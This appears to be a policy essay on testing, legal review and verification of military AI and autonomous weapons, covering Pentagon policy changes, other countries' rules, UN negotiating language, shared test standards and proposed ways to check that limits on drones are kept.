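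### Faster weapons, fewer testers

In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, a deadline that passed in September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

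Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and attributed much of the difficulty to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is. The American and UN definitions are more similar than their wording suggests. The American directive covers weapons that "select and engage" targets, while the UN text also includes "identify", but the directive defines selecting a target as identifying it for attack.

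In the Pentagon's military AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. He wanted troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their release, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is such a requirement, though it's unclear whether the board may waive it.

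By then Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than the people buying a weapon would judge whether it works in combat. In May 2025 he reduced its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military officers and one senior executive). He expected to save more than $300 million a year, most of which must have come from outside contractors, since 48 jobs cost far less than that. The office was then overseeing more than 200 programmes, and the cut took it from one employee for every two or three programmes to about one for every five.

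Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. He was partly right, since the army, navy and air force run most of the trials and DOT&E mainly examines their plans and results. Still, someone has to insist on action when a service ignores a bad result, as the army did with Patriot's repeated misclassification of aircraft. The office existed then too and didn't prevent the shootdowns, so independent testers are no guarantee, but halving their number seems unlikely to improve matters.

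The office also wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI, under which testers withhold some data from developers. It now has far fewer people to check that programmes follow the manual.

Cheap drones could easily avoid independent testing. US law requires a major weapons programme to complete independent operational tests before full production, but a drone that costs a few thousand dollars may never count as a major programme. Directive 3000.09 requires testing whatever the programme's size, but in practice the service that wants the drone would mostly check its own compliance.

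The Pentagon has continued to reorganise how it buys these weapons. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued guidance in November meant to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. The guidance may not change much for autonomy, because many counter-drone weapons defend a base under an operator's supervision and were already exempt from the senior review.

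### What other countries publish

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is adopted policy for the whole ministry and, unlike the American directive, covers planning software as well as weapons. Project teams must assess safety and ethical risks, test their systems and keep evidence throughout a system's life. Each major branch of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Riskier projects need approval from more senior officials, and the most serious cases can reach ministers.

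France has published more about principles than about tests. In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee advised the government to reject fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partial autonomy under human command. The defence procurement agency, DGA, tests French weapons but has published no equivalent of JSP 936. Israel says its military lawyers review new weapons, but it has published almost nothing about how it tests their software. China's Central Military Commission issued new rules on testing military equipment in February 2022. State media described trials under realistic combat conditions, but China has published no rules specific to autonomous weapons.

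| | Who tests | Who approves | Waiver | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The armed services, with DOT&E overseeing major programmes | Senior officials, twice, unless exempt | Yes, for the senior review | The directive, the AI test manual and some test reports |
| Britain | Project teams and suppliers | Responsible AI officers, senior officials or ministers, depending on risk | Not public | JSP 936, but not individual assessments |
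| France | DGA and the armed forces | Not public for AI specifically | Not public | Ethics advice and general policy |
| Israel | The defence ministry and armed forces | Not public | Not public | General statements on legal review |
| China | Military test units | Not public for AI specifically | Not public | Summaries of general equipment rules |

"Not public" means that a country may have rules it hasn't published. China certainly tests its drones, since it wants them to work. But an army has a stronger selfish reason to test whether a drone hits trucks than whether it spares buses. Outsiders can't tell how much China or Israel does of the second kind of testing.

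### Who has to conduct a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A country that buys a drone must do this review, as must the country that built it. No state has to publish the result or show it to anyone.

Whether a government has joined the protocol is a poor guide to whether it reviews its weapons. The United States never joined, but it has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. During the last week of the UN talks, Ukraine's delegate said that some countries outside the protocol have effective procedures and some inside it have none, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one session. Almost every country has adopted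 the duty to do reviews, but it operates in perhaps a sixth of the countries bound by it. Estimates usually put the number of states known to have a procedure below 30, though others may do reviews quietly.

A lawyer reviewing a weapon asks whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The last answer depends mostly on the soldier for a rifle, but for a drone that picks its own targets, it depends on how well the software distinguishes a truck from a bus. The lawyer therefore needs the drone's test results, and her approval covers only the conditions tested. She might clear the drone for open roads by day but not for towns.

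Updates make this much harder because most fall between those that obviously require another review, such as training the drone to attack delivery vans, and those that don't, such as fixing the code that reports battery level. A retrained model, for example, might find more trucks but also attack slightly more of the wrong vehicles.

The American directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. UN delegates spent part of their final week debating the word "substantial". Mexico and others disliked it, and Britain preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons already use that word. Engineers cannot determine from either word how much change is too much.

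A numerical threshold would help, but the rule must also say which version the engineer should compare each update with. Suppose a model needs a new review if its rate of wrongful attacks rises by more than 10%, and each weekly update raises the rate by 2%. If the engineer compares each update with the previous week's version, no update triggers a review, although after a year the rate is 1.02⁵², or about 2.8, times what the lawyer approved. Comparing each update with the version she approved would trigger a review at the fifth update.

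*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on the example of cyber weapons, which also keep changing after legal review, to consider when a learning system should be reviewed again. A weapon that learned during a mission would be the extreme case, because there would be no finished version to examine. The lawyer would have to review the limits on what it could learn, or the army would have to switch learning off before the weapon left the base.

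### "Should" and "must" in the UN text

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 used the word "should" for legal reviews, although most states are already required to conduct them. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings, recorded complaints that reviews, testing and training were only recommendations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the section could itself become the basis for law.

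By the final week of September, the draft said that states "must" conduct reviews, in accordance with their obligations under international law. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate still counted legal reviews among the paragraphs with "must" just before the group adopted its report. In the same statement, she limited them to each state's existing obligations.

On that reading, changing "should" to "must" didn't strengthen the text much and may have weakened it. "Must" repeats a duty that parties to Additional Protocol I already have and adds nothing for other countries, whereas "should" was at least a recommendation to every state. The British delegate thought the real value was in a sentence encouraging governments to share how they do their reviews. She had a point, since many of the states without a review procedure could copy one.

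Testing seems to have stayed a recommendation. Türkiye's list of "must" paragraphs didn't include it, although the list wasn't meant to be complete. In December the draft called for testing with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". By the final week the draft no longer included the word "realistic", and Australia and Mexico asked to restore it. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", which is reasonable for a simple weapon that testers can fully try out on a range.

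A researcher from Utrecht University objected to another deletion, that of the word "variable" before "environments". Without it, the researcher warned, the text would allow tests in a narrow range of conditions that didn't match actual use. The drone that passed all its trials on dry roads and then failed in snow would have satisfied such a rule.

Ukraine took one of the strictest positions on testing. Its delegate called realistic simulations pivotal and said that any responsible user of these weapons must care whether they are reliable and predictable. Ukrainian units are among the heaviest users of AI-guided drones, so Ukraine's position shows that a country at war doesn't always see testing rules as a burden.

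The final report still dropped reliability and predictability, along with explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch adds that it also dropped references to design and development. This matters because engineers can fix faults most cheaply at those stages. The terms were vague, since nobody had said how predictable a weapon had to be. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan suggested adding "sufficiently" or "adequately", which would have made the terms easier to accept but no clearer.

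The Utrecht delegation gave a better answer. It argued that the law already requires some predictability, because a commander can't judge whether an attack is proportionate without foreseeing its effects. It proposed replacing each word with a specific requirement where it applied. Instead of "traceable", for example, the text would say that states should keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct what a weapon did. An inspector can check whether a log exists but has no way to check the word "traceable" by itself.

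The group's chair later told delegates that the agreed measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to a United Nations transcript. The testing and review elements count as endorsed, but they set no pass mark or common method and include no duty to disclose the results.

### Could countries share a standard?

**Common test protocols** would have several armies test the same things in the same way. The National Security Commission on AI recommended in 2021 that the United States and its allies develop international standards for testing and using autonomous weapons, and the governments at the 2024 REAIM summit promised to discuss testing protocols. A protocol for autonomous weapons is still only a proposal.

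The statistical case for a shared testing standard is strong. If five allies each run 6,000 trials of the same drone without a failure but can't combine their results, each can show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.05%. If they use the same method and software version, they can pool the trials and show that the rate is probably below 0.01%.

Under **mutual recognition**, one country would accept another's test results without repeating the tests. The United States, Britain, France and Germany have already written joint test procedures for ordinary weapons so that they could use each other's data. Civil aviation regulators also rely on each other's certificates, but not unconditionally. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Europe's regulator insisted on its own review before it let the aircraft fly again. Mutual recognition has only been proposed for autonomous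 weapons, and NATO's unfinished certification standard would have been a natural starting point.

**Shared test ranges** have progressed furthest. NATO's range for uncrewed systems in Latvia is operating, and the AUKUS countries agreed in 2024 to use each other's facilities to test hypersonic missiles. Sharing a range saves money and lets allies watch each other's trials, but it doesn't settle what the trials should measure.

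Incident databases for military AI have only been proposed. Armies would use them to report faults and near misses so that others could look for the same problem. NASA has run a similar system for American aviation since 1976, and it works largely because pilots who report their own honest mistakes get some protection from punishment. A military version would need similar protection, because an officer who reports that a drone nearly hit an ambulance may lose his career.

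**Civilian standards.** Armed forces could also adapt civilian engineering standards. ISO, the international standards body, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, in 2023, and the engineers' association IEEE has one on the transparency of autonomous systems. Companies use both, but applying them to weapons is mostly a proposal. American, Chinese and Russian experts all take part in the ISO committee on AI, whereas no allied group includes all three countries. But these standards mainly cover how an organisation works. A company could fully comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and still build a drone that attacks buses, and neither standard addresses an enemy's attempts to deceive a weapon, such as by putting tape on a truck's roof.

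The most common objection to all of this is the need for secrecy, which is a reasonable concern. An enemy could use a list of the conditions in which a drone fails to defeat it, and the test pictures have to stay hidden from developers too. Allies could publish the categories they test, such as snow, jamming or heavy civilian traffic, and share the pictures and scores only with each other. This would be of little use between rivals, who would have to take each other's word that they had run the tests.

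Others worry that standards can't keep up with the weapons. International standards often take three years or more to write, and Ukrainian engineers change their drones' software within weeks. A standard that set a required accuracy for a particular camera would be out of date before anyone signed it. A standard that required armies to rerun a fixed set of automated tests after every update could last much longer, and the tests might take only a few hours each time. Live trials are slower, and an army that is losing ground will skip some of them whatever it has signed, though it could at least record which ones it skipped.

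Armies also face different threats, so a test that suits one may mislead another. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in 100,000 missions on dry roads and once in 50 in snow, a country that flies 1% of its missions in snow would have an overall error rate of about 1 in 4,800. A northern ally that flies 40% of its missions in snow would have a rate of about 1 in 125 with the same drone. A single shared pass mark would hide this difference. If the first country reported its results separately for each condition, the ally could work out its own rate and would probably ground the drone until spring.

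## Could anyone check that limits on military AI are kept?

No known method can prove that a drone will never select its own targets. Inspectors could establish other things, such as whether a person ordered a particular attack, but mostly afterwards and only if the drone's owner cooperated. Diplomats use "verification" to mean checking whether another government is keeping an agreement, while testers use it to mean checking a weapon against its specification.

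Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are much more hopeful about rules on computing in data centres, which they think governments could verify within those five years. All the methods for checking a weapon's software or its human commands are still proposals.

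### Why software is hard to inspect

Two drones that look identical can differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's command. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider a weapon that already finds and tracks targets and then waits for a "go" signal. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Even an inspector who read all of the weapon's code would not know what it was running the next day, because the software could be changed after the inspection.

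A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, so nuclear inspectors had to distinguish two missiles that looked the same from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, experts told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but they can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

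Inspection also exposes secrets. If a pattern of tape on a truck's roof fools a drone, an inspector who studies the drone's software may discover this and tell his own army. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that better AI could make governments less willing to share any data, because they have to consider what a rival might learn from it years later.

### Sealed records of human commands

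Gubrud and Altmann suggest checking what a weapon did instead of what it could do. Under their scheme, a person would have to order every attack, and each attack would leave a record that is hard to alter:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, turns this record into a short code called a hash and stores it with the time of the command.
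3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the record of a particular attack and compute its hash again. If the codes match, nobody has changed the record.

A hash function turns a record into a code that reveals nothing about the record. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) ran the nearly 40,000 words of Genesis through a common hash function and got 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different code.

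Matching codes and times would show that a console sent a command before the weapon fired, but not that the record was accurate when the army sealed it. An army could also have someone press the button whenever the software picked a target. *A-Tag* (2026), a paper on marking digital files, describes a way to prove that a live human was present when a device signed a file. This might stop an army from replacing the operator with a script, but an operator who approved every target without assessing it would still pass the test.

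An army could also leave the glass boxes off some of its drones. Suppose it registers 5,000 attacks in a year, including 100 in which software chose the target. If the records are accurate, inspectors who open 150 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But they can't find any of those 100 attacks this way if the army never registers them. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests looking for other signs, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the army has operators for. He says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

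The scheme also depends on a radio link, and armies want autonomy mostly for places where they don't have one. A looser rule might let an officer set a drone's targets, area and time limit before launch. The army could then seal those instructions and recover the drone's log if it came back. If the drone exploded on its target while out of contact, the instructions would be the only record.

Governments could try this without a treaty. Altmann suggests a trusted intermediary could hold the codes as a confidence-building measure. A country accused of letting software kill civilians could then open one record to show who gave the order.

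### Inspecting wiring, chips and code

Mittelsteadt would let inspectors examine only the parts of a drone that matter to the rule, such as the part that releases the weapon. The operating system and most other parts would stay closed. The inspectors would trace where a command to fire can come from. If it can come from a closed part, they would have to assume that AI could send it. A simple program between the parts could let navigation software pass on coordinates but block it from ordering the weapon to fire.

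This would prove that the drone's own AI couldn't fire the weapon on the day of the inspection. The owner could rewire the drone the next day, or put the AI at the other end of the radio link, where it would look like a human operator. Harack and colleagues note that the drone would still depend on a link in the second case, so the rule would still have some effect.

Inspecting weapons for AI chips would not reliably show whether limits are kept. Ordinary processors can run simple AI, especially in small drones, and a drone that uses AI only to navigate may need the same chip as one that uses it to select targets.

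Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code to check whether the owner has changed the software since an inspection. But an army that updates its drones every week would change the hash every week, and each update would need another inspection. Alternatively, a sensor could monitor the faint radio emissions of the drone's computer and raise an alarm when the pattern changed. Mittelsteadt cites research in which this method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But even one false alarm a day per 1,000 drones would mean ten a day from a fleet of 10,000. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) warns that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could set off such an alarm and look like a violation. The alarm would then make the crisis worse instead of reassuring the rival.

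More recent proposals build the check into the hardware. Harack and colleagues describe a facility monitored by both governments, where engineers would load an approved model onto a drone. The drone would encrypt the model with its own key, and inspectors would record the resulting fingerprint. They could check the fingerprint later, perhaps even in the drone's wreckage, without reading the model. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware, and developing it might take several years.

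Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, imagine a tamper-resistant chip that would enforce a rule, such as requiring a human in the loop. They call the idea quite speculative. One open question is how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out. Such chips would therefore be more useful for preventing an accidental war than for limiting what armies do in a deliberate one.

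### Wreckage and visible limits

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues for investigating after an attack, using drone forensics. The gas station strike in Zaporizhzhia shows why it matters who investigates, since outsiders have not confirmed the code that Ukrainian officials say they read. Even if wreckage shows that a drone was able to select a target, it may not show that the drone did so in that attack. An owner could program its drones to erase their memory, and a victim could plant false code. A neutral laboratory that examined several drones from different sites would be harder to fool.

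Governments could instead limit things that outsiders can see. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties likewise banned whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, since inspectors can see bomb bays and the points where weapons attach. But he thinks it is too late for such a ban, because about 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft.

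A government could evade a limit on numbers by hiding drones or fitting explosives to civilian ones. Drone workshops are much easier to hide than uranium plants, and inspectors used to miss even nuclear sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts how an older system of safeguards concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect others.

Limits on place or distance, such as the 500-metre rule for patrol boats, are easier to check because radar shows a violation whatever software the boat runs. Limits on range fall in between, because a rival can estimate range from a drone's size but the owner can add a bigger battery.

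### When have limits on weapons held?

In the CNAS study, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They found that success depends on whether governments want a limit and whether they can make it work. Governments are more likely to want one if the weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A limit is more likely to work if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in combat, governments can tell whether others are obeying, and only a few countries have to take part.

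Whether governments keep a limit on a weapon depends most on its military value. They gave up little when they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, because they can still use lasers that dazzle an enemy for a while. Poison gas is a better test because it is useful. Even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Most governments have still avoided using gas in war, partly because they fear that the enemy would respond with gas too. Syria's government used it against its own people, who couldn't respond that way.

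Whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference. Simple bans generally lasted longer than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on aerial bombing. Complicated rules worked mainly in peacetime between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 2022 CNAS still counted the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as largely successful. Some European countries have since left them because they fear Russia, so a ban can hold for decades and then weaken when members feel threatened.

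The same factors give quite different results for two proposed limits on military AI:

| Factor | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Rule that humans decide on nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| Military value of what it forbids | High where jamming cuts off pilots | Low, unless leaders expect to die in a first strike |
| Horror | Strong | Extreme |
| Clarity | Good for soldiers on foot, poor for vehicles with people inside | Good for a fully automatic launch, poor on how much a human must judge |
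| Ability to obey | Harder as jamming gets worse | Easy |
| Ability to check | Poor before an attack, slightly better after | Almost none |
| Countries needed | Dozens, because the parts are cheap | Nine |

Armies have a shared reason to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since none wants such weapons used against its own soldiers. But an army will hold back only if it thinks the enemy is doing the same, and it can't tell from a soldier's death whether the drone was piloted or autonomous. Sealed records would help establish which it was. The ban might well discourage exports and hold in peacetime, but it would probably fail in a war that one side was losing because its piloted drones were being jammed.

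The nuclear rule has better prospects even though it is harder to check. CNAS says a rival probably couldn't observe limits on AI in nuclear command. But leaders gain little from secretly breaking a rule that leaves the launch decision to them, and an automatic launch system doesn't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. This reasoning doesn't always hold, since the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter retaliation system secret. By some accounts, Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was true and still retaliate if it was.

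### Do unverifiable limits reward cheats?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Autonomous weapons could be even easier to hide, because one software update might turn thousands of permitted drones into banned weapons overnight.

Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator any benefit. Verification would fail that test if a government removed the limits through a software update on the first night of a war. Such an agreement would also constrain some governments more than others, since a government with a free press and engineers who talk openly would find it harder to cheat. Altmann, who supports a ban, accepts that the fear of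 secret cheating can push honest governments to cheat too.

Gubrud and Altmann point out that governments regularly respect bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, even though these bans have no compliance measures. But unlike gas, those weapons were not very valuable. An overnight software update would also be risky, because an army would be relying in war on software it had hardly tested. Gubrud and Altmann expect the large trials needed to make autonomous weapons effective to be hard to conceal. However, an army could do much of this testing openly if the rules still allowed autonomous attacks on vehicles.

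Governments that insist on near-certainty can also lose a useful agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

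A rule needs more checking when governments have more to gain by breaking it. Suppose a government gains 10 from secretly breaking a rule and loses 50 if it is caught. Cheating then benefits it on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If it gains only 1, a 2% chance of getting caught is enough to cancel the expected benefit. The nuclear rule is probably closer to the second case most of the time, so weak verification is a poor reason to reject it. Critics have a much stronger argument about drones that hunt soldiers, because an army close to defeat could gain a great deal from using them and the threat of later punishment would do little to deter it.
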